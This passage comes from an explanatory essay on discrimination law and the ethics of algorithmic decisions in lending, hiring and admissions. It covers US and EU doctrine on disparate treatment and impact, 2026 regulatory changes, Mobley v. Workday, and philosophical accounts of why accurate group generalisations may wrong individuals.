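Some specialists have read the ban more narrowly. Course notes in Portland State University's *Personnel Selection, Placement, and Classification* state that an employer may consider group membership if doing so makes the test more accurate without increasing its adverse impact. The calibrated rule would meet both conditions in Case 1, but in the table it lowers B's pass rate from 6% to 2%. An employer who relied on this reading would take a risk because the statute contains no such exception.

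Whether or not a language model's rating of a résumé counts as a "test", another part of Title VII makes it unlawful for race or sex to be a motivating factor in any employment practice, even if other factors played a part. Business necessity can justify a neutral practice with unequal results, but it is no defence to intentional discrimination. The law makes a narrow exception for jobs in which sex, religion or national origin is a genuine qualification that the business reasonably needs, but the exception does not extend to race.

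### Exceptions for age and medicine

US lending rules let a credit-scoring system use age, but not race or sex. The CFPB's current *§ 1002.6 Rules concerning evaluation of applications* requires a system that uses age to be based on data and statistically sound, and to treat applicants aged 62 or over at least as favourably as younger ones.

Suppose group B in the lending example consists of people aged 62 or over, and group A of younger people. The calibrated rule is lawful in Case 1, where it scores short-history applicants higher in B than in A, and unlawful in Case 2, where it scores them lower. If both groups are under 62, for example people in their twenties and people in their forties, the lender may calibrate in either case.

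This permission covers only scoring systems fitted to data. A lender that relies on judgement may consider age only to assess something else about the applicant, such as whether they will retire before repaying the loan. A lender that uses a language model to assess loan files, with no weights fitted to repayment records, would probably count as relying on judgement.

The same rule bans some generalisations that don't mention sex. Lenders may not use statistics on how likely any category of people is to have children and therefore lose income. They must also assess part-time income based on the applicant's own circumstances, even if group averages would predict it better.

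Title VII and the credit rules do not govern how doctors diagnose patients, so they did not prevent the use of race in kidney and lung formulas. The Affordable Care Act separately bans discrimination by hospitals that receive federal money. In 2024 the US health department issued a rule under that law requiring these hospitals to make reasonable efforts to identify which of their decision tools use race, sex or age, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from them, but the rule did not forbid the tools. Courts can also allow tools that use group membership, as a Wisconsin court did when it approved separate risk tools for men and women.

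### Changing a decision because of its racial results

An employer can leave race out of every score and still change its decision after seeing how each racial group scored. In *Ricci v. DeStefano*, the city of New Haven hired experts to design promotion exams for firefighters. If the city had used the results, it would have promoted no Black firefighters. It feared that Black candidates would sue it for disparate impact, so it threw the results out. Other firefighters who had done well then sued it for disparate treatment.

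The Supreme Court ruled for the firefighters, holding that New Haven had rejected the results because of race and that the gap in scores did not justify this. To reject results because of race, an employer needs a "strong basis in evidence" that it would lose a disparate impact case if it kept them. *Algorithmic Fairness and Statistical Discrimination* (2022) uses the case to illustrate how reducing disparate treatment can increase disparate impact, and vice versa.

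In *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard* (2023), the Supreme Court ruled that Harvard and the University of North Carolina could not lawfully favor some applicants because of their race in order to admit a diverse class. As in *Manhart*, the Court insisted on treating people as individuals. Universities may still consider what an applicant writes about how race has affected their life, provided they credit the person's own experience or character and not their race.

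The law is less clear on whether a university may choose a neutral criterion to change the racial make-up of its class. *Proxy Discrimination After Students for Fair Admissions* notes that litigants have questioned this practice since the ruling, which makes Hellman's first-generation preference less legally secure.

### Using group data to build or check a model

A developer can use group data without giving it to the finished model. *Mitigating Bias in Algorithmic Hiring* (2019) found that some companies selling hiring tests did this. They compared how often a model selected each group, and removed fields that correlated with group membership until the rates were close enough. The finished model never received anyone's race or sex, so by this reasoning no individual decision involved disparate treatment.

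Several scholars defend at least some uses of this kind. *On the Legal Compatibility of Fairness Definitions* (2019) points out that disparate treatment depends on intent, which an algorithm can't have, so a race field in the code does not settle whether disparate treatment occurred. It also reports a narrow reading of Ricci, on which the Court was largely protecting firefighters who had spent time and money preparing for the exam. Few people prepare that way for a screening algorithm. *Don't let Ricci v. DeStefano Hold You Back* (2022) adds that New Haven acted after the exam, whereas a developer who adjusts a model during training has not yet made a decision about anyone.

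*The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024) defends the more limited practice of choosing, between two equally accurate hiring models, the one that rejects fewer people from group B. The paper argues that the Harvard ruling does not forbid this choice, because it does not give any applicant extra points for race. It also argues that the ruling rested on the Constitution's Equal Protection Clause, which does not directly bind private companies. This second argument is weaker than it looks, because Harvard is private and the Court applied the same standard to it through a statute on federal funding. The paper concedes that training a model to equalise selection rates may be legally doubtful.

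Lohaus, Kleindessner and colleagues (2022), in *Are Two Heads the Same as One?*, give a technical reason for that doubt. They trained image-recognition networks on photographs of celebrities to make judgements such as whether a person was smiling. During training they penalised each network for giving "yes" more often to one group than to another, and they tried twelve penalty strengths. They tested how well a simple classifier could recover the person's group from the network's last layer. In 71 of 72 combinations of task and group, a stronger penalty tended to make the group easier to recover, and in 62 of them the trend was statistically significant. In one task the classifier identified gender with 98% accuracy.

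They then built a network that equalised the rates openly. It computes an ordinary score f and a guess g at the person's gender, here 0 for a woman and 1 for a man, and says "yes" when

f + a·g + b > 0

With a = 2 and b = −1, a woman needs a score above 1 and a man a score above −1. The two parts can be merged into a single network that has no gender input or visible gender output but still applies both cutoffs. On some tasks, this network made nearly the same decisions as the penalised networks. Lohaus and colleagues could also identify people whom a penalised network rejected but would have accepted if they had looked like the other gender. They conclude that both methods involve disparate treatment and cite the 1991 ban on different cutoffs.

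This is good evidence about training for equal selection rates, at least with photographs, which reveal gender more readily than most job applications do. It is not evidence against every use of group data in training. Pope and Sydnor's method, for instance, uses group data in training but does not give any applicant a different cutoff because of their group.

The law more clearly permits using group membership to check a finished model than to fit one. Under the CFPB's lending rule, a lender may use information in a "self-test" that it may not consider when evaluating an applicant. That section of the rule has no similar exception for fitting a model. A lender could therefore use race to discover that its blind scores are wrong in both groups, as in Case 1, and still be unable to correct them by adding race.

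### Sensitive data under the EU AI Act

EU law directly addresses the use of group data to detect and correct bias. Organisations may normally process "special categories" of personal data only on narrow grounds. These categories include ethnicity, religion, health and sexual orientation, but not sex or age. The EU AI Act originally let providers of high-risk AI systems, which include many systems for hiring and credit scoring, process special categories for this purpose. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) replaced that provision with a broader one, Article 4a. According to IAPP's *Rewriting the rules of AI*, Article 4a has been in force since 27 July 2026.

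Article 4a also covers organisations that use high-risk systems, and providers and users of other AI systems and models, so a company that builds a general-purpose language model can rely on it. The processing must be strictly necessary, and other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, must not be enough. The organisation must restrict and document access to the data, keep them from other parties, record why it needed them, and delete them once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.

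These conditions suit an audit or a correction during training, but not a lender that wants every new applicant's ethnicity in order to produce calibrated scores, because that use would continue for as long as the lender made loans. The ban on access by other parties may also make it hard to give the data to an outside auditor. Article 4a permits the processing of data but doesn't specify which corrections are lawful. A developer who used the data to set different cutoffs for different groups would still have to satisfy discrimination law, although Lohaus and colleagues note that the EU allows more latitude than the US for correcting unequal results.

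Article 4a does not require organisations outside the high-risk provisions to look for bias. The Act does require providers of high-risk systems to do so, but the 2026 changes postponed the obligations for many of these systems to 2027 and 2028 (Orrick, *EU AI Act Update*, 2026). Until then, providers may use the permission in Article 4a to prepare.

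## How the law treats neutral criteria, proxies and unequal results

A system that never uses group membership can still break the law. US law allows some disparate impact claims, which challenge a neutral criterion because of its results alone. It also treats the use of a neutral criterion as intentional discrimination if someone chose it as a proxy for a protected attribute. During 2025 and 2026, the federal government largely stopped enforcing disparate impact rules but kept the rule against deliberate proxies.

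### Griggs and the steps of a claim

In the 1960s Duke Power, an electricity company in North Carolina, required a high school education or a passing score on a general intelligence test for certain jobs. In the 1960 census, 34% of white men in the state had finished high school, compared with 12% of Black men. Lower courts found that the company had not meant to discriminate. In *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), the Supreme Court held that the requirements violated Title VII anyway, because they excluded Black workers at a much higher rate than white workers and neither requirement was significantly related to doing the job well.

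Congress wrote a version of this test into Title VII in 1991. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), an opinion by the Justice Department's legal advisers, describes how a claim now proceeds:

1. The applicant shows that a particular practice causes a disparate impact.
2. The employer has to show that the practice is job-related for the position and consistent with business necessity.
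3. If the employer succeeds, the applicant can still win by showing that it refuses to adopt an equally effective practice with less impact.

### The four-fifths guideline on the lending example

In 1978 the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, and three other federal bodies adopted the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures. Under the guidelines, the agencies generally treat a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of disparate impact. The guidelines apply to employment, but the same ratio can be calculated for loan approvals.

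| Lender | A approved | B approved | Lower rate as a share of higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case 1, blind | 80% | 50% | 63% |
| Case 1, blind with postcode | 82% | 95% | 86% |
| Case 1, calibrated | 80% | 100% | 80% |
| Case 2, blind | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Case 2, blind with postcode | 98% | 55% | 56% |
| Case 2, calibrated | 100% | 50% | 50% |

The blind lender fails in Case 1 and passes in Case 2, and adding the postcode reverses both results. The calibrated lender narrowly passes in Case 1, where A now has the lower rate. So a developer can't tell whether its system will pass by looking at which rule it has adopted or whether the model contains a proxy.

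The guideline is a rule of thumb, and courts also look at whether a gap could be due to chance. The ratio depends on how selective the decision is. Selection rates of 10% and 7% fail although they differ by only three points, while rates of 100% and 81% pass although they differ by 19.

### Justifying a practice and finding an alternative

The blind lender in Case 1 has a plausible defence. People with long job histories repay at 90%, and people with short ones at 74%, so using job history helps the lender avoid losses. An applicant from B would then have to propose a better alternative.

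The calibrated rule is more profitable and approves everyone in B, but if the groups are races, a lender that used it would commit disparate treatment. If the lender instead dropped job history, it would approve all 2,000 applicants, and its profit would fall from $195,000 to $190,000. Whether a practice that lowers profit by less than 3% is "equally effective" depends on how strictly a court reads those words.

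Adding the postcode would work better than either. The lender would approve 450 more people in B and 20 more in A, and earn $19,500 more. An applicant complaining of race discrimination could therefore ask the lender to use a field that correlates with race.

Employers usually defend a test by "validating" it, which means collecting evidence that it measures something the job requires. By the Office of Legal Counsel's count, the Uniform Guidelines list 34 pieces of documentation as essential when an employer relies on statistics showing that a test predicts performance. Under the Guidelines, employers should also investigate, where feasible, whether a group that gets lower scores performs worse on the job. This resembles a check of calibration by group, although the Guidelines are better known for comparing selection rates.

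### Indirect discrimination in the EU and the UK

European law has a similar doctrine called indirect discrimination. EU directives apply it to a neutral provision, criterion or practice that puts people from a protected group at a particular disadvantage. The organisation must then show that it has a legitimate aim and that its means are appropriate and necessary. Under the UK's Equality Act 2010, the practice must be a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim. Neither the directives nor the Act sets a numerical threshold like the four-fifths rule. For race and sex, both cover loans as well as jobs.

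The main difference from US law is that a European organisation must show that it needed the practice it used, whereas a US applicant must prove that a better practice exists. An obvious alternative therefore counts against the European organisation. In Case 1, the blind lender would have to explain under European law why saving $5,000 justified refusing 500 people in B.

In *Essop v Home Office* (2017), civil servants had to pass a skills test to be eligible for promotion, and the pass rate of ethnic minority candidates was about 40% of the white candidates' rate. Nobody could explain the gap, and the UK Supreme Court held that the claimants didn't have to, as long as they could show that the test put their group at a disadvantage. The ruling matters for people rejected by an opaque screening model, because they may be able to show that the model disadvantages their group without knowing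 how it works.

### Criteria that someone chose as a stand-in

A bank that refuses everyone who lives in North in order to avoid lending to group B is intentionally discriminating, even if its application form never mentions race. The CFPB kept this rule in April 2026 when it removed disparate impact from its lending regulation. The new official commentary, quoted by the consumer advocacy group NCLC in *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B*, covers neutral criteria that stand in for a protected characteristic if someone "designed or applied" them "with the intention of advantaging or disadvantaging" people because of it. The law firm Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026) also concludes that liability for proxies remains.

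Because the rule includes the word "advantaging", it covers choices meant to help a group as well as choices meant to harm one. A lender that added the postcode in Case 1 because it wanted to approve more people from B could be liable, even though a lender that added it only to improve its predictions would make the same loans.

Intention here usually means purpose, and knowing about an effect is not enough. In *Personnel Administrator of Massachusetts v. Feeney* (1979), the Supreme Court upheld a state's preference for military veterans in government jobs, although more than 98% of the state's veterans were men. It did so because the legislature had adopted the preference to reward veterans, not to keep women out, even though that effect was easy to foresee. *Feeney* was a constitutional case, but the Office of Legal Counsel applies the same idea to employers under Title VII.

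European courts have sometimes found discrimination regardless of motive. In *James v Eastleigh Borough Council* (1990), a 61-year-old man had to pay 75p to use a public swimming pool while his wife, also 61, got in free. The council gave free entry to everyone who had reached the state pension age, then 60 for women and 65 for men. It meant to help pensioners, but the House of Lords ruled that this was direct sex discrimination because the man would have got in free if he had been a woman. UK courts have generally confined this reasoning to criteria that match the protected trait exactly, so it wouldn't cover a postcode where 90% of residents belong to B.

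In *CHEZ Razpredelenie Bulgaria* (2015), the EU's top court considered an electricity company that had put its meters six or seven metres up in a mostly Roma district, too high for residents to read, and at normal height elsewhere. The Court said that this would be direct discrimination if the company had done it for reasons related to ethnic origin, even though the rule applied to everyone in the district. It left the Bulgarian court to decide whether that was the case.

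### A proxy that nobody chose

In Case 2, the blind model uses the postcode only because it improves predictions. Nobody designed the model to disadvantage people in B, and the lender may not know that it does. Such a lender's use of the postcode would probably not meet the US test for an intentional proxy.

The lender's position is weaker once an audit shows that the postcode predicts repayment only because it tracks race. The commentary covers criteria "applied" with a forbidden intention as well as those designed with one. If the lender keeps using the postcode because it is profitable, it could cite *Feeney* to argue that it accepts the harm to B but does not seek it. An applicant could answer that the lender now knows it is judging people by what their race predicts. The pension fund in *Manhart* lost even though its only motive was cost, but it had used sex openly. The wording of the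 CFPB's rule doesn't settle whether *Feeney* or *Manhart* is the better comparison.

Technical tests can help with only part of this question. The method of Datta and colleagues can locate a step in a program that closely matches a group and affects the result, but it can't show why the step is there. To show why, an applicant needs evidence about people, such as emails in which staff discuss the postcode. A disparate-impact claim doesn't require this evidence because it doesn't depend on anyone's intention. Removing such claims therefore matters more for fitted models than for rules written by a person who can be questioned about them.

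A rule based only on intent also gives a lender a reason not to audit its model, since someone could later use the results as evidence of what it knew. Under a rule based on effects, a lender that runs an audit can fix a problem before anyone sues.

### What the federal agencies changed

In April 2025 President Trump issued an executive order that told agencies to eliminate disparate-impact liability as far as possible. A year later the CFPB removed the "effects test" that had been in the lending regulation since 1977. It argues that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act bans discrimination "on the basis of" race and similar traits but has no language about effects, unlike other statutes that the Supreme Court has read to allow disparate-impact claims. The old regulation had relied on congressional reports from the 1970s, which said that *Griggs* should guide the courts. NCLC objects that Congress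 amended the Act several times over 50 years without rejecting the effects test. The change took effect on 21 July 2026, and the National Fair Housing Alliance has sued in federal court to cancel it.

On 30 June 2026 the EEOC rescinded guidance on voluntary affirmative action plans, according to the law firm Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance* (2026). In October it rescinded its 2012 guidance on arrest and conviction records, which are the subject of the ban-the-box laws, but said employers need not abandon lawful practices they had adopted because of the guidance. The EEOC also plans to withdraw the Uniform Guidelines. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the proposal has gone to the White House for review, and the law firm Ogletree Deakins notes that such plans do not change existing law. The federal personnel office, OPM, has already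 removed references to the guidelines from its hiring regulations.

In August 2026 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law and some lending law, announced that it would no longer bring any disparate-impact claims. Under the *Federal Trade Commission Policy Statement Regarding Disparate-Impact Claims and "Unfair Discrimination" Claims*, the agency will still bring claims of intentional discrimination in lending and check whether a neutral policy hides a discriminatory motive. The FTC also agreed to modify obligations from three earlier settlements.

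The FTC statement criticises some methods of detecting unequal results. It lists the four-fifths rule among "suspect methodologies" and objects to inferring people's race from their surnames and addresses, because critics have found high error rates for minorities. Coots and colleagues had to infer race this way in their lending audit. The objection is fair, but most lenders are not allowed to ask applicants their race, so an outside auditor often has no better method.

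### The Justice Department's argument and the replies

In an opinion of 9 June 2026, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel concludes that the EEOC's guidelines are unconstitutional. It reasons that the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection requires equal treatment but not equal results, and that the government may not pressure private employers into racial discrimination that it could not practise itself. In its view, the guidelines create such pressure. Nearly every job requirement burdens some group more than another, so an employer who fears a lawsuit has a reason to watch its racial numbers and adjust its decisions, as New Haven did with its firefighters' exam.

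The Office accepts some disparate-impact claims, but it reads Title VII as a way to detect practices that were probably intentional discrimination, and limits claims to that purpose. An employer would only have to show that a practice is a reasonable way to serve a valid purpose. Aptitude tests, SAT scores, background checks and high school graduation requirements would count as job-related from the start. Applicants would have to prove that the practice itself caused the gap, and that an alternative would work just as well without extra cost or burden. If the lender in Case 1 were an employer making the same choices, its $5,000 saving would probably defeat the proposal to drop job history.

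This reading is hard to reconcile with *Griggs*, where the Supreme Court struck down a high school diploma requirement even though lower courts had found no intention to discriminate. The Office replies that the facts pointed to a serious risk of intentional discrimination. Duke Power had segregated its jobs by race, and it introduced a new test requirement on the day Title VII took effect. The reading is also difficult to reconcile with the wording of the 1991 law, which requires the employer to demonstrate that a practice is job-related and doesn't mention any presumption in the employer's favour.

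The Office's best support is a more recent case, *Louisiana v. Callais* (2026), in which the Supreme Court limited a part of the Voting Rights Act that Congress had written in terms of results. Officials are now liable only where the circumstances strongly suggest intentional discrimination. According to Husch Blackwell's summary of their response, former EEOC leaders say the case concerned race-based redistricting and has no bearing on employment. They also point out that since 1964 Title VII has prohibited practices that "deprive or tend to deprive" people of opportunities, which is language about effects. The Supreme Court, having decided *Callais*, may still find the argument from it persuasive.

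Legal Theory Blog's *Kim & Johnson on the Constitutionality of Disparate Impact* (2026) presents a reply by law professors Pauline Kim and Olatunde Johnson. They argue that disparate impact doctrine doesn't conflict with the Constitution, because Title VII has never required employers to hire in proportion to race. They add that the Office gives no evidence that the doctrine forces employers to discriminate. This is a good objection to the Office's central claim. New Haven's decision shows that the incentive to discriminate exists, but one city's decision doesn't show how often employers act on it, and New Haven lost its case. Kim and Johnson also stress that the standard is in the statute's text and that the Supreme Court has applied it for decades.

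One of the former leaders, former EEOC chair Charlotte Burrows, argues in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* (2026) that the doctrine is one of the few existing checks on AI screening, because it tests whether any screening device measures what the job requires. Under the Office's reading, an employer who bought a résumé-scoring model would have much less reason to check whether it does.

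### What still binds courts, and what state law keeps

The Office's opinion guides federal agencies but does not bind courts. It can't amend Title VII or overrule *Griggs*, so rejected applicants can still bring disparate-impact claims against employers. The FTC's statement, by its own terms, binds neither the agency nor the public.

The CFPB's change is more formal because it is a regulation. But since *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), federal courts have had to decide what a statute means without deferring to the agency. The Supreme Court ruled in 2015 that the Fair Housing Act covers disparate impact, so someone refused a mortgage can still bring such a claim. It has never ruled on whether the Equal Credit Opportunity Act does, and someone refused a car loan would first have to persuade a court that the CFPB has misread that Act. The US housing department proposed in January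 2026 to repeal its disparate-impact regulation, but this would leave the 2015 ruling in place.

Federal withdrawal still matters in practice because an agency can demand a lender's records. A rejected borrower sees only their own decision and is unlikely to discover that the lender approves 80% of one group and 50% of another.

State law fills part of the gap. NCLC names California, Illinois, Massachusetts, New Jersey and New York as states with strong laws against credit discrimination. New York's financial regulator has reminded lenders that decisions with a disparate impact may be unlawful there. Maryland added protection against discriminatory effects to its housing law in May 2026. The CFPB's interpretation of a federal statute should have little influence on how state courts interpret their own states' laws.

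Some states and cities have also written rules for automated systems. An Illinois amendment that took effect in January 2026 made it a civil rights violation for employers to use AI that has a discriminatory effect, or to use zip codes as a proxy for a protected class. Because the law names zip codes, an applicant does not have to argue that they can serve as a proxy. New York City's law on hiring tools, enforced since 2023, requires an annual audit that reports each group's selection rate as a share of the highest group's rate. The four-fifths rule uses the same ratio, but the city's law does not set a minimum for it.

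### Mobley v. Workday

The best-known US case about AI screening tests several of these rules together. Derek Mobley sued Workday in 2023. He says that since 2017 he has applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that use Workday's recruiting software. According to HR Dive, all of them rejected him, often immediately or in the middle of the night, so he inferred that a machine had made the decisions.

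The complaint in *Mobley v. Workday* alleged both intentional discrimination and disparate impact, according to the court's 2024 order. After two rounds of motions, only the disparate-impact claims went forward, on race, age and disability. This pattern is to be expected when the alleged discrimination comes from software, because an applicant who has seen only rejection emails knows nothing about anyone's motives.

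On 22 June 2026 Judge Rita Lin ruled on Workday's latest motion to dismiss. Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion* that claims under California's employment discrimination law can proceed because the plaintiffs allege that Workday builds and runs its tools from its California headquarters. The judge held that Workday can be directly liable under that law for its own part in the decisions, even if an applicant lives outside California. One state's law may therefore protect applicants across the country if enough software companies are based in that state.

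The judge also allowed a disability claim based on the allegation that hiring tools can pick up proxies for illness, such as medical leave or employment gaps that fit a course of treatment, and screen people out because of them. She dismissed one plaintiff's new claim of discrimination against Asian Americans without ruling on its merits, because the plaintiff hadn't asked permission to add it. The dismissal did not affect Mobley's own race claim.

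At this stage the court assumes that the plaintiffs' factual claims are true, so the ruling doesn't establish that Workday discriminated. Workday calls those claims false, and told HR Dive that its technology looks only at job qualifications and "not protected traits like race, age, or disability." If that description is accurate, it is a defense to a claim of disparate treatment but not to one of disparate impact.

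The plaintiffs may struggle to get the evidence they need. Workday says it tests its products for bias, but in May 2026 a judge refused to make it hand over the data from those tests. Maatman, Brown and Underwood report in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing And Applicant Data* that attorney-client privilege protects the data because Workday's lawyers had selected them and used the results. A company can therefore audit its model through its lawyers and keep the findings out of court. This gives companies less reason to avoid testing, but it doesn't give applicants any more information.

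### Neutral policies said to target a group

In October 2026 the Supreme Court agreed to hear a case about admission to selective school programmes in Montgomery County, Maryland. The admissions policy doesn't mention race, but a group of parents says the county designed it to reduce the number of Asian American pupils. The Court will consider when a race-neutral policy that allegedly targets a racial group violates the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection.

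In 2024, the Court declined to hear a similar case about a selective high school in Fairfax County, Virginia. After the school changed its policy, Asian Americans' share of offers fell from 73% to 54%. An appeals court found no disparate impact on them because their share of offers was still higher than their 49% share of applicants. Justice Alito objected that this reasoning would allow a school to discriminate on purpose as long as the targeted group still did well. The appeals court compared Asian Americans with other applicants in the same year, as the four-fifths guideline would, while the parents who challenged the policy compared them with how they would have done under the old one.

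The Office of Legal Counsel has already taken the position that a neutral action intended to change the racial balance is intentional discrimination against the group that loses by it. If the Court agrees, a public university could not lawfully adopt a preference for first-generation students, which is Hellman's example, in order to admit more Black and Latino students. A ruling about public schools would not directly bind private companies, but courts could apply the same reasoning to them under Title VII and the lending laws.

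The reasoning fits schools better than it fits some lending decisions. A school has a fixed number of places, so a policy that admits more pupils from one group must admit fewer from others. When the lender in Case 1 adds a postcode to reach more borrowers in B, it also approves 20 more people in A and refuses nobody it would otherwise have accepted.

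## Whether accurate generalisations about groups wrong individuals

In *Manhart*, the Supreme Court accepted that women live longer on average and still held that an employer could not charge each woman more. The Court was interpreting a statute, so the ruling doesn't settle whether there is a good moral reason for such a ban. Philosophers have proposed several reasons, which lead to different conclusions about the lending example. To set label bias aside, suppose the repayment records are accurate. Suppose also that A and B are racial groups and that B is the disadvantaged one.

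### Treating people as individuals

Critics often say that statistical discrimination fails to treat people as individuals. Nobody can treat people as individuals if that means judging them without generalising. Viganò, Hertweck and colleagues (2022), in *People are not coins*, report Frederick Schauer's objection that evidence about one person also depends on generalisations. A lender can learn something about an applicant from six years of rent paid on time only because people who pay their rent usually repay loans. In Liu and Liang's (2020) example, calling someone "sweetie" suggests that the two people are a couple only because people who talk that way usually are.

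In *Treating People as Individuals*, Eidelson (2013) avoids the objection by interpreting the demand differently. People may generalise, but they must respect each person as autonomous, as someone who has partly shaped their own life. According to *Respect, Individualism, and Colorblindness* (Eidelson 2020), this requires taking due account of what a person's "self-defining choices" reveal. A lender who refused a B applicant because of race, without reading ten years of records on how that applicant has handled money, would clearly violate the requirement. But Eidelson also argues that racial inferences need not be disrespectful and that respect can sometimes require them. For instance, the same qualification may have taken more determination to earn if the applicant faced discrimination along the way.

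According to Viganò and colleagues, Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen reads the demand as a duty to judge people accurately, using all the relevant information that is reasonably available. This reading favours the calibrated rule, because the blind lender ignores information it could have. Eidelson's version does not clearly favour either lender, because job history is the only evidence of an applicant's choices in the file and both lenders use it. The blind lender applies one average to everyone with a short job history and the calibrated lender applies two, one for each group, but neither learns anything more about a particular applicant. Neither version rules out accurate racial generalisations, so both will seem too permissive to anyone who hoped that respect for individuals would.

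Viganò and colleagues propose a stricter version. They compare a car insurer that predicts a driver's accidents only from that driver's own record with one that also uses the records of other drivers of the same age. They consider the second method wrong unless something outweighs the wrong, as when a doctor in an emergency uses group statistics to save a patient's life. But both lenders use data from other people's loans, as almost every predictive model uses data from other people, so this objection applies to both and gives no reason to prefer either.

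### Harm and demeaning treatment

Lippert-Rasmussen's own view is that discrimination is wrong because of its harms, with extra weight given to people who are badly off through no fault of their own. On this view the blind rule does badly in Case 1, where it refuses 400 people in B who would have repaid. In Case 2, 300 of the extra borrowers in B repay and 200 default, so the verdict depends on how harmful a default is. If a default hurts a borrower more than one and a half times as much as a repaid loan helps one, those applicants are better off on the whole when the lender refuses them.

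A harm account has more trouble with discrimination that nobody notices. If police secretly use race to decide whom to watch, and the people they watch never find out, it is hard to point to much harm. Many people would still say that the police had wronged the people they watched.

Deborah Hellman's account of demeaning treatment can explain such cases. It holds that discrimination is wrong when it treats some people as having lower moral standing. Whether an act does this depends on its history and social meaning. On this account, a school demeans Black pupils by seating them separately, even if all the seats are equally good, but demeans nobody by seating pupils by surname. Hellman (2020) argues in *Big Data and Compounding Injustice* that explicit classification by race or sex is more likely to demean people than a neutral criterion with unequal effects.

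The calibrated lender explicitly classifies people by group in both cases. In Case 2 it refuses members of a disadvantaged race because of their race, which could easily demean them. In Case 1 it refuses 200 members of the better-off group, which is less likely to suggest that they are inferior. The rule may therefore be wrong in Case 2 but acceptable in Case 1.

One difficulty is that people disagree about what an act expresses, and it is unclear what a number inside a lender's software expresses to anyone. Lennie (2025) objects that such accounts pay too little attention to how people's social surroundings affect their autonomy. In *Discrimination and Disrespect*, Eidelson instead locates the intrinsic wrong in an attitude of disrespect. A statistical model has no attitudes, so on that view any disrespect must come from the people who build or use it.

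### Compounding an earlier injustice

Hellman also defends a separate principle that people have a moral reason not to compound an earlier injustice, even when the data are accurate and nobody is demeaned. Someone compounds an injustice if they make its harm worse by taking the injustice, or its direct effects, as their reason for acting.

Hellman's clearest example is a life insurer that charges Amy more because a partner has abused her. Victims of abuse are more likely to die in the coming year, so the higher price accurately reflects her risk. But the abuse, which has already harmed Amy physically, now also costs her money. *Patterned Inequality, Compounding Injustice, and Algorithmic Prediction* (Eidelson, 2021) describes a case that Hellman uses to show the limits of the principle. An entrepreneur opens a shop near a competitor who is struggling after a robbery. This adds to the harm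 of the robbery, but the entrepreneur compounds the injustice only if the robbery or its effects were a reason for opening the shop.

Switching to neutral data fields may not help. In another of Hellman's examples, employers have discriminated against Darnell because of his race, so he earns less than he otherwise would. A lender stops using income and turns to credit history, health and marital status. Discrimination may have influenced all of these too, and the lender would then still be penalising him for its effects.

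The principle can count against either rule in the lending example. In Case 2, B's short-history applicants repay at only 60%. If past discrimination explains that rate, the calibrated lender compounds the injustice by refusing them. In Case 1, B's short-history applicants repay at a high rate, but half of B has a short job history, compared with a fifth of A. If employers caused that difference by refusing to hire people from B, the blind lender compounds the injustice by counting short histories against them.

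Hellman doesn't think this reason is always decisive. It may make a difference only for applicants who fall slightly short of the usual standard. B's short-history applicants in Case 2 fit that description, since the lender would lose an average of $50 on each loan to them. A lender that accepted the loss could still be at a disadvantage against competitors that didn't, so Hellman suggests a law may be needed to make all insurers or lenders follow the same rule.

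Eidelson doubts that compounding injustice is a distinct wrong. The victims in Hellman's examples are all badly off through no fault of their own, and that alone is a reason not to make their lives worse. The same reason would apply equally to someone whose life expectancy is short because of an inherited illness. Hellman leaves open whether people should also avoid compounding misfortune, but is more confident that they should avoid compounding injustice. The principle also misses some familiar cases of discrimination. A minimum height for prison guards excludes many women, but the height difference between women and men does not result from injustice.

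Eidelson instead looks at the pattern of inequality. When race is closely linked to income and jobs, it becomes a useful guide for employers, and their reliance on it may discourage people from gaining skills, as in the Coate–Loury model. Segregation concentrates the resulting disadvantages in the same families and neighbourhoods, and stigma makes other people less willing to help. Accurate selection tends to reproduce this pattern, even if the selector knows exactly who will perform best. The objection would be just as strong if the pattern had arisen innocently.

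On this view, an accurate generalisation can be a bad basis for policy without wronging the person it is applied to. Eidelson's argument also depends on results. In his example, a bank relaxes its criteria to lend to more Black applicants, many of whom then default and end up worse off. If this widens racial inequality overall, his argument favours the original criteria. Applying it to Case 2 would therefore require finding out how the extra borrowers in B fare in later years.

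### When a belief needs more evidence

Some philosophers think a generalisation can wrong someone before anyone acts on it. In 1995 the historian John Hope Franklin, who was Black, was hosting a dinner at the Cosmos Club when a woman handed him her coat check and asked him to fetch her coat. Suppose almost every other Black person in the building worked there. Her evidence would have been strong, but it still seems wrong of her to have assumed he did too.

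Rima Basu holds that someone who bases a belief about a person on accurate group statistics fails to relate to them as a person. Sarah Moss holds that the believer must keep in mind that this individual may be an exception. Renée Jorgensen Bolinger argues that the believer is at fault for accepting a claim on too little evidence, given how much a mistake would harm the other person. Moral encroachment is the general idea that a belief can need more evidence when the moral stakes are high.

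Richard Arneson and Michael Levin deny that it is wrong to form a belief about someone from statistics. One can also accept that the stakes matter but apply them to actions instead of beliefs. As with a loan, the worse a mistake would be, the more likely an assumption must be before someone acts on it. If acting on a wrong assumption does 99 times as much harm as acting on a right one does good, the threshold is 99%. So the woman at the club could have thought it 95% likely that Franklin worked there and still asked at the desk.

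This reply works well for lending, where a predicted 60% chance of default explicitly allows that the applicant may repay. A system that reported only "will default" would be more open to Moss's objection. But a careful probability is little help to an applicant who would have repaid and is still refused the loan.

### Hedden's argument from coins

Philosophers have also asked what fairness requires of the prediction itself. Hedden (2021), in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, examines eleven proposed criteria, including calibration within groups, equal error rates and equal selection rates. He describes a prediction that is obviously fair and checks which criteria it fails.

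1. Each person receives a coin at random. Its label gives its true chance of landing heads.
2. Each person then goes at random to room A or room B. The rooms play the part of social groups.
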